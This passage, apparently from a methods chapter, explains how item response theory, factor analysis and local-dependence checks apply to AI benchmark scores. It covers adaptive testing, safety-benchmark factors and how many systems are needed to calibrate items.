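The research group Epoch AI applies a similar approach to real scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. They treated each benchmark as one item and fitted a 2PL-shaped curve to its percentage scores. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They left out systems with results on three or fewer benchmarks because these would be poorly linked to the rest.

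Ho and colleagues checked the scale against an outside measure, the length of task that a system can complete, judged by how long the task takes people. The estimated abilities explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of this length, while the 18 single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. This shows the value of pooling many benchmarks, but they did not report how well a simpler pooling method would have done.

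Such a scale is least reliable for the newest benchmarks. Most systems score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates these benchmarks' difficulties. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, guards against this by first fitting ten anchor benchmarks that each link older and newer systems and still separate the recent ones. Benchmarks with few scores therefore can't distort the scale that connects the two groups.

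*Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to pooled results from agents and obtained an ordering similar to Epoch's for 74 matched language models. But it kept only the scaffold with the highest success rate for each language model and benchmark. A language model's ability estimate may therefore combine results from several scaffolds, each selected for its high score.

Helm and colleagues tested IRT on real data by hiding most of a complete matrix. In one test, they predicted each system's full score on 18 tasks from HELM, the Stanford suite, using eight answers per task. The mean of the eight answers was off by 9.2 percentage points on average, and their IRT baseline was off by 34.3. On a second suite, the errors were 8.1 and 13.9 points. On HELM, the IRT error was 34.8 points with one answer per task, so eight times as much data barely reduced it. This suggests that the IRT model fitted those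 data badly, not that it had too few answers.

Helm and colleagues' own method compares the text of systems' answers to similar questions, so systems need not share any items. With eight answers per task, its error was 10.9 points on HELM, slightly worse than the plain average, and 6.0 points on the second suite. Other methods predict missing scores from benchmark totals alone. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents one such method, BenchPress, and a way to estimate which of its predictions are reliable.

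### Item information and saturation

To shorten a test, an evaluator needs to know how much each item contributes to the estimate of θ. The usual measure is Fisher information, which for the 2PL is

I = a²P(1 − P)

When a = 1, an item at the system's level has P = 0.5 and information of 0.25. An item three units too easy has P = 0.95 and information of about 0.045. The system was almost certain to solve it, so we learn little from a correct answer. Five or six such items provide about as much information as one well-matched item.

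High discrimination makes an item more informative, but over a narrower range of ability. With a = 2, the matched item has information 1.0 and the item three units too easy has 0.01.

If the answers are independent once ability is known, information adds up across items, and the standard error of θ is approximately 1/√ΣI. The standard error grows as accuracy approaches 100%, because items that a system almost always answers correctly add little information.

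This explains saturation, the point at which a benchmark has become too easy to separate the best systems. The chapter *Reliability* calculates reliability separately at each level of ability, as 1 − SE²/Var(θ), where SE is the standard error at that level. The table applies this formula to a benchmark of 100 items, all with a = 1 and b = −1, taken by systems whose abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

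| Ability (θ) | Expected accuracy | Standard error of θ | Reliability at this ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.75 | 0.43 |

If abilities are normally distributed, the overall reliability is 0.93. The problem at abilities near 3 barely affects this average, because few systems have abilities that high.

Scoring the same answers with an IRT model would show the problem but not solve it. In a Rasch model, the sum score already contains all the information the answers provide about θ, so separating the top systems requires harder items.

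### A short fixed test

The simplest way to use fewer items is to give every new system the same small subset. The evaluator first calibrates the whole benchmark on earlier systems, then chooses perhaps 100 items. Each new system answers only those, and the evaluator estimates its θ while holding the item parameters fixed.

The evaluator can then predict the system's accuracy on the full benchmark. Suppose a system answers 100 of 1,000 items and gets 70 right. If its θ implies an average chance of 0.62 of solving each of the other 900, it should solve about 558 of them. Its predicted accuracy is (70 + 558)/1,000, or 62.8%. The prediction is lower than 70% because the 100 items it answered were easier than the rest.

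Two early methods of this kind for language models were tinyBenchmarks (2024) and metabench (2025). According to *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026), tinyBenchmarks groups items with similar parameters and takes a representative from each group, while metabench divides the range of abilities into bands and takes the most informative item for each band, so that the test covers both weak and strong systems. Each system still has to answer many items meant for weaker or stronger systems.

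### An adaptive test

An adaptive test chooses the next item using the answers so far. Li and colleagues' version, called ATLAS, works like this:

1. Start with an ability estimate of 0 and ask the item whose difficulty is closest to it.
2. Update the estimate after the answer. With a standard normal prior and an item with a = 1 and b = 0, a correct answer would raise it to 0.41 and a wrong one would lower it to −0.41.
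3. Calculate the information of every remaining item at the new estimate.
4. Ask one of the five most informative items, chosen at random so that different systems don't all get the same few.
5. Repeat until the standard error falls below a set limit, with at least 30 items and at most 500.

Li and colleagues removed items from five benchmarks if nearly every system solved them or if they barely correlated with the total score. They then calibrated the remaining items on 90% of their systems and tested ATLAS on the other 10%. The table compares ATLAS at a standard error limit of 0.1 to 100 random items, both scored with IRT. The errors are average absolute differences from the results on all the remaining items, and those for accuracy are in percentage points.

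| Benchmark | All items | Asked by ATLAS | Error in θ: ATLAS / random | Error in accuracy: ATLAS / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 / 0.167 | 4.8 / 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 / 0.103 | 2.3 / 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 / 0.240 | 2.0 / 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 / 0.150 | 3.9 / 2.6 |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 / 0.183 | 3.2 / 2.9 |

ATLAS used between about 1% and 11% of the items. It estimated θ at least as well as 100 random items did on every benchmark, and much better on ARC and HellaSwag, but it predicted accuracy less well on three of the five benchmarks. An evaluator who only wants the full-benchmark accuracy would need fewer items with ATLAS, but could get similar or better predictions from 100 random ones.

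The reported standard errors also look too small. If errors are normally distributed, a standard error of 0.1 implies an average absolute error of about 0.08. The average error was close to that or lower on ARC and TruthfulQA, but about 0.15 on the other three benchmarks. Part of the difference may arise because Li and colleagues used different estimation methods for the short and full tests. Calibration errors and dependence between items could also contribute, although their diagnostics found strong dependence in only a few pairs of items.

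Li and colleagues also tested how well rankings from different items agree. They split each benchmark into random halves and ranked the systems on each half. On WinoGrande, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.943 for accuracy and 0.981 for θ. The correlation was also higher for θ on the other four benchmarks, but by at most 0.011. The differences were larger when the rankings came from two related tests. The correlation between rankings on GSM8K and the elementary mathematics section of MMLU was 0.504 for accuracy and 0.738 for θ.

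### Is it the scoring or the choice of items?

Unlike the usual practice, an adaptive test chooses the items and scores the answers with an IRT model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* separates the effects of these two changes by comparing random items scored by accuracy, random items scored by IRT, and adaptive items scored by IRT. It calibrated a 2PL on 102 language models, then tested six others on six benchmarks, at 61 to 94 points during each model's training.

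The two main measures were how far a system's rank on one benchmark was from its accuracy rank on another benchmark of the same skill, and how much its score fluctuated between successive points in training. Lower is better for both.

| Measure | Items | Random, accuracy | Random, IRT | Adaptive, IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank distance | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
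| Rank distance | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation in training | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation in training | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Fluctuation in training | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 100 items, rank distance improved by 8.2 places, of which IRT scoring accounted for 6.3. Fluctuations fell by 13.7 points, of which the adaptive choice of items accounted for 11.7. With 500 items, the whole method improved rank distance by less than one place but still halved the fluctuations.

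Earlier critics wrote of a "false promise" of IRT because short fixed tests made scores less stable. The study confirmed this for tinyBenchmarks, whose scores fluctuated by 30.5 with 100 items, compared with 19.8 for accuracy on random items. Adaptive tests did not have this problem, so the instability came from those fixed tests and not from IRT itself.

Adaptive tests can also vary in length. In one study, researchers stopped testing once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring systems on a leaderboard. For one language model, the test used about 20 HellaSwag items at the start of training and more than 80 halfway through.

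### Random items and a regression

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* omits an obvious alternative from its comparison, which is to give a new system random items and predict its full score with a regression fitted to earlier systems. Ridge regression does this by giving each item a weight and penalizing large weights, which makes it less likely to fit chance patterns in the earlier data.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 systems. The methods included the two prediction methods from tinyBenchmarks, P-IRT and GP-IRT. P-IRT predicts the answers to unasked items from θ, as in the short-test example, and GP-IRT averages that prediction with a weighted mean of the observed answers.

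In the first experiment, the new systems were a random quarter of all the systems, so they resembled the earlier ones. In the second, the earlier systems were the weakest half and the new ones the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in predicted accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Similar systems, 50 items | Similar systems, 200 items | Stronger systems, 50 items | Stronger systems, 200 items |
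|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| P-IRT | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For similar systems and 50 items, GP-IRT cut the error of the plain average by 1.5 points and the regression cut it by 1.9, so IRT added nothing a simple regression could not provide. Most of the benefit came from knowing how earlier systems' answers to a few items related to their full scores. With 200 items, the IRT methods were slightly ahead.

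Zhang and colleagues' average results don't quite support their claim that a plain average beats every other method if it can use twice as many items. With 100 random items, the plain average had an error of 3.3 points, while the regression had an error of 2.9 with only 50. With 200 items, however, the plain average roughly matched the best methods with 100. If items are easy to run, running more of them is a reasonable alternative.

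Bowyer and colleagues improved on the ridge regression by choosing items that predicted the full score without duplicating one another, and by including pairs of items as predictors as well as single items. When there were 30 or 50 earlier systems and items were scored right or wrong, this gave smaller errors and better rankings than the IRT methods. Their regression also improved predictions from the items that tinyBenchmarks had selected, which suggests that the IRT-based prediction in tinyBenchmarks was a weak point. With very few earlier systems, however, GP-IRT had the smallest errors but not the best rankings.

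These regressions solve a narrower problem than IRT does. They predict the score on one benchmark and require all the earlier systems to have answered the chosen items. They don't put systems that answered different items on a common scale or choose the next item for a particular system.

### Systems stronger than the calibration group

New systems are often stronger than the ones used for calibration. In this case, the regression's error with 50 items rose from 2.9 to 13.6 points. It had learned only from weak systems, so it probably predicted scores close to theirs. The IRT methods lost much less accuracy, perhaps because their curves can extend beyond the abilities in the calibration group, but they no longer beat the plain average.

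The only method that beat it on average was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). AIPW predicts a new system's result on each item from earlier systems' results, then corrects the average prediction using the items the new system answered. If the predictions are useless, the method behaves much like a plain average. It reduced error modestly, by an average of 12.6% with 50 items and 2.3% with 200. Bowyer and colleagues also found that a method of this type worked best for stronger systems, and they advise against using their own short tests for systems much better or worse than the earlier ones.

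ATLAS did better in a milder test, in which Li and colleagues calibrated ARC on 2,998 systems released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The error in θ rose from 0.084 to 0.126, and the error in predicted accuracy from 3.2 to 4.4 points. However, later systems are not always stronger, so this split by date is weaker evidence about the frontier than Zhang and colleagues' split by accuracy.

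*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* explains a weakness of adaptive tests at the frontier. Items that no system in the calibration group solved all receive the same maximum difficulty. The test quickly gives these items to a stronger system, but the IRT model can't be used to identify which of them are harder. If two new systems each solve a different 20 of 40 such items, the evaluator can't determine which result is better until other strong systems have answered the items and the evaluator has recalibrated them.

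## Do machines have a single ability, and are their answers independent once it is known?

Short tests, adaptive tests and linked scales all estimate one θ per system and multiply probabilities across items, so they rely on IRT's assumptions of a single ability and local independence. If systems differ in both reading and arithmetic but the IRT model has only one ability, local independence fails as well. Among systems with the same θ, some will be better at reading and others at arithmetic, so success on one arithmetic item will still make success on another more likely. Analysts look for a missing ability by counting the factors behind a set of scores, or by checking pairs of items for correlation that θ does not explain.

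### How to count abilities

Factor analysis is a method for finding a few unobserved factors that could produce the correlations between a set of tests. A test's loading on a factor describes how strongly the two are related. With a single factor, the loading is the correlation between the test and the factor, and its square is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains.

The eigenvalues of the correlation table give a first idea of how many factors there are. Each is the amount of variance along one direction in the data, and for eight tests they add up to 8. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, or 56% of the total, and the other seven are 0.5 each. That pattern suggests one factor. If the tests instead form two unrelated groups of four, with correlations of 0.8 inside each group, the first two eigenvalues are both 3.4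 and the other six are 0.2.

Chance correlations push the first eigenvalue above 1 even when the tests are unrelated. Parallel analysis, which J. L. Horn introduced in 1965, corrects for this. The analyst generates many random datasets of the same size and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of those at the same rank in the random data.

Fit indices measure how well a given number of factors reproduces the correlations. One is the root mean square error of approximation:

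RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df(N − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far the observed correlations are from those the factors imply, df is the degrees of freedom, and N is the number of systems. Values below about 0.06 conventionally count as close fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline that has no correlations. A CFI of 0.95, the usual minimum, means the factors remove 95% of the baseline's excess discrepancy.

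### Eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from up to 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. Five of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard instead rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Health-ORSC covers harm that depends on context, and TruthfulQA rewards true answers to questions that invite falsehoods.

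Each system answered each item once, at temperature 0. The researchers fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, so every system received eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 systems that had a valid mark for every retained item.

One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97.

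| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Ability on HarmBench correlated at 0.89 with ability on SORRY-Bench, and both correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77). Systems that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm.

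The third factor is the least certain. Parallel analysis supported three factors in one version and two in another, and RMSEA never reached close fit, a known problem with so few tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore treat "at least two abilities" as the robust conclusion. The scoring method could also have contributed to the third factor, because the two benchmarks that define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, were the only ones scored by matching strings of text. The others were scored with trained classifiers, language models or a similarity measure.

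Fitting each benchmark separately could also hide items that depend on two abilities. To check, the researchers fitted IRT models with one to four abilities directly to all the items, calibrating on some systems and predicting the answers of the rest. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the IRT model gave to a held-out answer was 0.660 with one ability, 0.674 with two, 0.681 with three and 0.684 with four. These gains are small for any one answer, but the matrix has about 677,000 answers, so they are strong evidence against a single ability, though the evidence for a fourth is much weaker.

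### General factors in capability benchmarks

Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning look much more like measures of one thing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 language models on ten popular benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. For a set of frontier systems, *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance. That component's eigenvalue was 9.53, compared with a 95th percentile of 1.79 in random data.

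Earlier results were more mixed. According to a review in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the first such study, by Burnell and colleagues in 2023, identified three factors in 29 language models' results on HELM. A later study settled on two. The researchers called one of these "artificial general ability", after Spearman's general factor in human intelligence. It had an average loading of 0.81 across all the benchmarks and explained 65.6% of the variance. A system's number of parameters explained only 25% of the variance in this factor.

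Safety benchmarks probably differ because some reward opposite behaviour. A system can't refuse everything and also answer every harmless request, whereas a larger or better-trained system can improve at science and mathematics together.

Even a dominant factor can leave some of the correlation between benchmarks unexplained. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) fitted one factor to leaderboard benchmarks and had to add five correlations between particular benchmarks before the fit was acceptable. Some of these could be explained afterwards. For example, IFEval, a test of following instructions, may be related to the mathematics benchmark because both involve technical notation such as LaTeX. But the paper calls the link between GPQA and MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, "somewhat puzzling".

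These studies also analyze benchmark totals, in which many differences between items cancel out. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* examined single items within MMLU subjects and found less uniformity. When the analysis included the probabilities that systems gave to answers, the first eigenvalue accounted for 56% of the variance in college biology and was almost eight times as large as the second. In abstract algebra, it accounted for only 26% and was less than twice as large as the second. Some abstract algebra items may require different skills, though guessing on hard items would also lower the first eigenvalue's share.

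### The choice of systems changes the factors

Like reliability, the size of a general factor depends on which systems are tested. Suppose ten benchmarks each measure a general ability plus a separate skill, and each skill has a standard deviation of 1. In a mixed group of old and new systems, general ability might have a standard deviation of 3. Any two benchmarks would then have a correlation of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, and the first eigenvalue would account for (1 + 9 × 0.9)/10 = 91% of the variance. If the same benchmarks were given to closely matched systems, whose general ability has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation would be 0.5 and the first eigenvalue would account for 55% of the variance.

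*One Capability or Many?* found a large general factor even among frontier systems, so mixing old and new systems isn't the only explanation for such factors. But frontier systems can still vary widely in ability. For a buyer choosing among five systems with nearly equal total scores, their separate skills may matter more than the general factor.

Selection can even create a trade-off between skills. If a leaderboard listed only systems with the same total score on two skills, any system stronger in one would be weaker in the other. The two skills would be perfectly negatively correlated in that group, even if they were unrelated or positively correlated among all systems.

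### Checking pairs of items with Q3

Factor analysis of totals can't reveal two items that are near-copies. The usual check for this is Q3, which Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. It works as follows:

1. Fit the IRT model and estimate every system's θ.
2. Subtract the predicted probability from each answer. If the prediction is 0.8, a success leaves a residual of 0.2 and a failure leaves one of −0.8.
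3. For each pair of items, calculate the correlation between their residuals across systems.

Q3 would be close to zero for the two items in the earlier example, because their correlation of 0.58 came entirely from differences in ability. Analysts often subtract the average Q3 of all pairs from each pair's Q3 and flag any pair whose adjusted value is above 0.20.

Li and colleagues did this for the five benchmarks in their ATLAS study of adaptive testing, each calibrated on more than 3,400 systems.

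| Benchmark | Mean Q3 | Pairs above 0.20 | Pairs above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| HellaSwag | 0.004 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| WinoGrande | 0.007 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| ARC | 0.011 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.011 | 2.1% | 0.6% |

They conclude that local independence holds reasonably well and attribute the exceptions to shared templates or topics. As a second check, they computed the RMSEA for the fit of the IRT models to the items. The values ranged from 0.044 to 0.069, which they count as good or acceptable.

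These results exclude items that the team removed because they barely correlated with the total score, and those probably include some that depend mainly on another skill. A small percentage can also represent many pairs. TruthfulQA's 627 items form 196,251 pairs, and 2.1% of those would be about 4,100.

### Items that cluster by their correct answer

A different method, applied to a different benchmark, found a strong pattern. The latent space item response model (LSIRM) extends the Rasch model by giving every system and every item a position on a map:

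log-odds of success = θ + easiness − distance between system and item

Two systems with the same θ can therefore do well on different items. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues fitted this model to the answers of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard.

Items from the same task often split into groups according to their correct answer. The 250 items of the Navigation task, for example, formed one cluster of the 145 items whose answer was "No" and another of the 105 whose answer was "Yes". To measure this, Luo and colleagues took each item's ten nearest neighbours in the same task and calculated how often they shared its answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.96 for yes/no items, 0.89 for true/false items and 0.37 for items with lettered options.

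Results on one logic task, Web of Lies, suggest why. A system called BgGPT solved all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. The data show only whether each answer was correct, but a system that always replied "Yes" would have exactly BgGPT's record. The two systems' accuracies are 49% and 51%, about the same as random guessing, and no single ability could explain both records.

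How strongly items cluster by correct answer also depends on the scoring procedure. A separate experiment with 18 systems tested two ways of finding a system's choice from the same prompt. One compares the probabilities of the option labels, such as "(A)" and "(B)", and the other compares the probabilities of the options' full text. The clustering was stronger when labels were scored.

### Two systems 14 items apart

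Luo and colleagues then gave every system an adjustable bonus or penalty for each of 41 possible correct answers, so a system could do better on "Yes" items than its θ and position on the map implied. These terms reduced clustering among yes/no items from 0.96 to 0.37.

A version of Phi-3-mini solved 3,253 items and a version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 3,239, but on 2,158 items only one of the two was right. When the researchers removed the estimated contribution of the answer categories from the scores, Phi fell from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. The median system moved 61 places.

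The new ranking shouldn't be treated as the correct one, because it depends on a convention for what counts as zero. The fit needs such a convention because adding a constant to all of a system's bonuses and subtracting it from the system's θ changes no predictions. The researchers made each system's bonuses average zero over the 41 categories, weighted equally. Seventeen of those categories are different numbers in one counting task, which has only 4% of the items. If they had made the bonuses average zero over items instead, removing the bonuses would have changed no ranks. When they estimated separate bonuses for each combination of task and answer, the median change was 22 places.

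The adjustment also did poorly when checked against another scoring method. In the experiment with text and label scoring, the two methods' rankings of 17 of the systems had a correlation of 0.98, but removing the estimated label effects lowered it to 0.88. The study is good evidence that systems with similar totals can have very different records, but weaker evidence about which system is better.

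### Why Q3 can be small when items cluster

The ATLAS and LSIRM studies used different benchmarks, so their results need not conflict. GSM8K questions, for instance, have numerical answers, not "Yes" or "No". Even in the same data, a small average Q3 could occur alongside strong clustering.

In a Rasch model, each system's θ makes its expected score equal to its actual score, so its residuals add up to zero. Positive correlations between items' residuals are therefore offset by negative ones, and with J items the mean Q3 is close to −1/(J − 1) whatever the pattern of correlations. This holds roughly for other IRT models too. For example, if a test has 50 "Yes" items and 50 "No" items, and residuals have a correlation of 0.30 within each half, the correlation across the halves must be about −0.31, and the mean over all pairs is −0.01.

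The share of pairs above 0.20 is more informative, and in this example it would be about half. But it misses weak dependence spread over many items. If the correlation within each half were only 0.05, the correlation across the halves would be about −0.07, and no pair would come near the threshold. But the variance of the difference between a system's "Yes" and "No" scores would still be nearly seven times its value under local independence, because thousands of small correlations add up.

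The clustering measure is instead sensitive to which items are neighbours on the map, not to the size of the effect that put them there. So ATLAS's figures are reassuring about near-duplicates, but they don't rule out a weak preference that affects hundreds of items.

### What dependence does to the estimates

When answers overlap, the data contain less information than the IRT model assumes. If n items are equally informative and each pair has a residual correlation r, they are worth about

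n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent items. Ten questions about one document with r = 0.3 are worth only 2.7, so a standard error calculated from those ten answers is too small by a factor of 1.9.

Estimates of discrimination can also be wrong. Suppose ten items relate equally to a common ability, which gives every pair a correlation of 0.2 on the continuous scale that factor analysts assume underlies right-or-wrong answers. Four of the items also share an unusual answer format, which raises the correlations among those four to 0.6. All ten items have a true loading of 0.45 on the common ability, but a least-squares fit with one factor gives the four items loadings of about 0.75 and the other six about 0.33. In the 2PL, these loadings correspond to discriminations of 1.9 for the four and 0.6 for the six, while the true value for all ten is 0.85.

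The estimated θ then partly measures how well a system handles the format. An adaptive test would make this worse, because an item's information rises with the square of its discrimination. The test would treat each of the four items as about ten times as informative as one of the others at the same level.

Alpha is too high in the same example. It is 0.77, although the common ability accounts for only 61% of the variance in the sum score, because alpha also counts the variance that the four items share through their format as reliable. Whether this format variance is error depends on the purpose of the test. A system that handles the format well will do so in every rerun, so in classical test theory this skill is part of its true score.

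The same concern applies to using IRT in training. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the criteria in a marking rubric as items and uses a two-parameter IRT model to turn a judge's verdicts into a reward for a language model. The proof that this method makes the best use of the verdicts assumes local independence, but if two criteria reward the same fact, the reward counts that fact twice.

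### Systems that make the same mistakes

Dependence between systems is a separate problem from dependence between items. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two systems both got an item wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The figure would be 33% if the items had four options and systems chose at random among the three wrong ones. Shared providers and architectures increased the correlation, and larger, more accurate systems had highly correlated errors. An ordinary IRT analysis can't detect this agreement, because a matrix of ones and zeros doesn't record which wrong answer a system gave.

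In contrast, when systems answer the same prompt repeatedly, their answers are close to independent. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) put each of 20 prompts to eight language-model classifiers 100 times. The eight sets of answers were consistent with independence on 19 of the prompts, and chance would produce about one exception in 20. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found the same for 15 systems that estimated rough quantities. Repeated answers by one system to one question had almost uncorrelated errors, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But when the researchers averaged each system's errors on each question, the averages had a correlation of about 0.65 between systems by robust measures. The systems' systematic errors were therefore largely shared, even though their random errors were independent. Errors in the answer key explained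 little of the shared error, and systems from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

IRT already predicts some of this agreement, because some items are harder than others. Suppose two systems each have an accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent, both would fail on 4% of the items. Now suppose both systems solve all of the easy half of the items, and each independently solves 60% of the hard half. Both then fail on 8% of all items, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, even though the errors are independent within each half.

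*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) generalizes this point. Whether systems agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent systems, and a baseline that includes item difficulty leaves less agreement to explain than one based on accuracy alone. A baseline with enough hidden factors can make any set of answers look independent. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) includes a baseline that adapts Yen's method to pairs of systems and adjusts their failures for item difficulty.

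The unadjusted correlation is the relevant one for some purposes, such as deciding whether to rely on a majority vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula above, the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. A majority vote gets those items wrong whether the judges share a bias or the items are hard.

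### Several abilities, item groups and interaction terms

The most direct remedy for a missing ability is to add it, as the 2PL with two or three abilities does. This model suits data like the safety benchmarks, where the factors are easy to interpret. In that study, the researchers built a separate 25-item test for each factor. When they instead spread the same number of items over all eight benchmarks, the correlation between the estimated and full rankings on TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60. However, models with several abilities need many parameters. The researchers' most flexible item-level models had up to 25,000 parameters for only 134 systems, so they preferred to fit each benchmark separately.

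If the dependent items form obvious groups, such as questions about one document, the analyst can give each group a small ability of its own:

P = σ(aθ + gη − b)

where η is the system's particular strength on that group and g is the item's sensitivity to it. This is called a bifactor or testlet model. The general θ no longer has to account for the groups' quirks. A simpler solution is to add up the marks within each group and treat the total as one item with partial credit.

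When the groups aren't obvious, the analyst can search for them. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses modification indices, which test whether two items are still correlated after accounting for the existing factors. Each added correlation improves the fit, as in the leaderboard study that needed five, but some may only fit chance patterns in that sample. Interaction terms like those in the LSIRM are more flexible, but they may also fit chance patterns.

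The argument about baselines for systems also applies to items, because an IRT model with enough abilities can make any response matrix look locally independent. Predicting hidden answers is a better test than fit. Luo and colleagues used 100 systems to compare a model that included tasks and answer categories with one that also included the map. Adding the map raised the typical probability given to a hidden answer from 0.70 to 0.72. The improvement appeared in all ten of their overlapping tests, so the map captured something real, at least for those systems and items.

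### What a sum score means when the assumptions fail

When a benchmark measures more than one ability, its sum score still has a true score and a reliability, but Grayson's theorem no longer guarantees that systems with higher scores tend to have more of a single ability. The score mixes the abilities, weighted by how many items of each kind the benchmark contains.

Such a mixture is useful if its proportions match the intended use. A company whose customers send half translations and half arithmetic problems may reasonably care about the average of the two. But the standard error of that average must account for dependence between items. Earlier, an accuracy of 80% on 500 independent items had a standard error of 1.8 points. If the items came in 50 groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within groups, the standard error would be 3.4 points.

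Adding up abilities that conflict is harder to defend. A system could raise its average on the safety benchmarks by refusing more requests indiscriminately, because more of the benchmarks reward refusal than penalize it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was also difficult to estimate from a short test. A ranking based on 25 adaptively chosen items had a correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking. The correlation was 0.96 after they reversed the scores on OR-Bench-Hard so that all three benchmarks measured strictness. This second average is more coherent, but it measures how readily a system refuses, not how safe it is.

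## How many systems does it take to estimate item parameters?

Every difficulty, discrimination and information value in an IRT analysis is an estimate, and its precision depends mainly on how many examinees answered the item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that human test data usually come from thousands of test takers, while evaluations of language models have far fewer examinees and many more items. In Truong and Koyejo's collection, the data for BFCL, a test of calling software functions, cover 93 models and 4,751 items.

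### Ten thousand parameters from a hundred systems

Suppose 100 systems answer 5,000 items. A 2PL model has two parameters per item and one ability per system, or about 10,100 parameters in total. The 500,000 responses average about 50 per parameter, but each ability estimate draws on 5,000 responses, while each item's two parameters are estimated from only 100. Adding another 5,000 items would double the data but barely improve the parameter estimates for the first 5,000.

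The table gives approximate standard errors for two items with a = 1. Half the systems solve the first item (b = 0) and about 16% solve the second (b = 2). The calculation assumes that abilities are normally distributed and treats them as known. The second assumption is nearly true when the benchmark has thousands of items.

| Systems | Error in a, medium item | Error in b, medium item | Error in a, hard item | Error in b, hard item |
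|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of systems, so halving them takes four times as many systems. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a classical recommendation of at least 200 examinees for a stable 2PL model. With 200 systems, the hard item's difficulty would have a standard error of 0.4. Reducing the standard error of discrimination to 0.1 would take about 700 systems for the medium item and 1,100 for the hard one.

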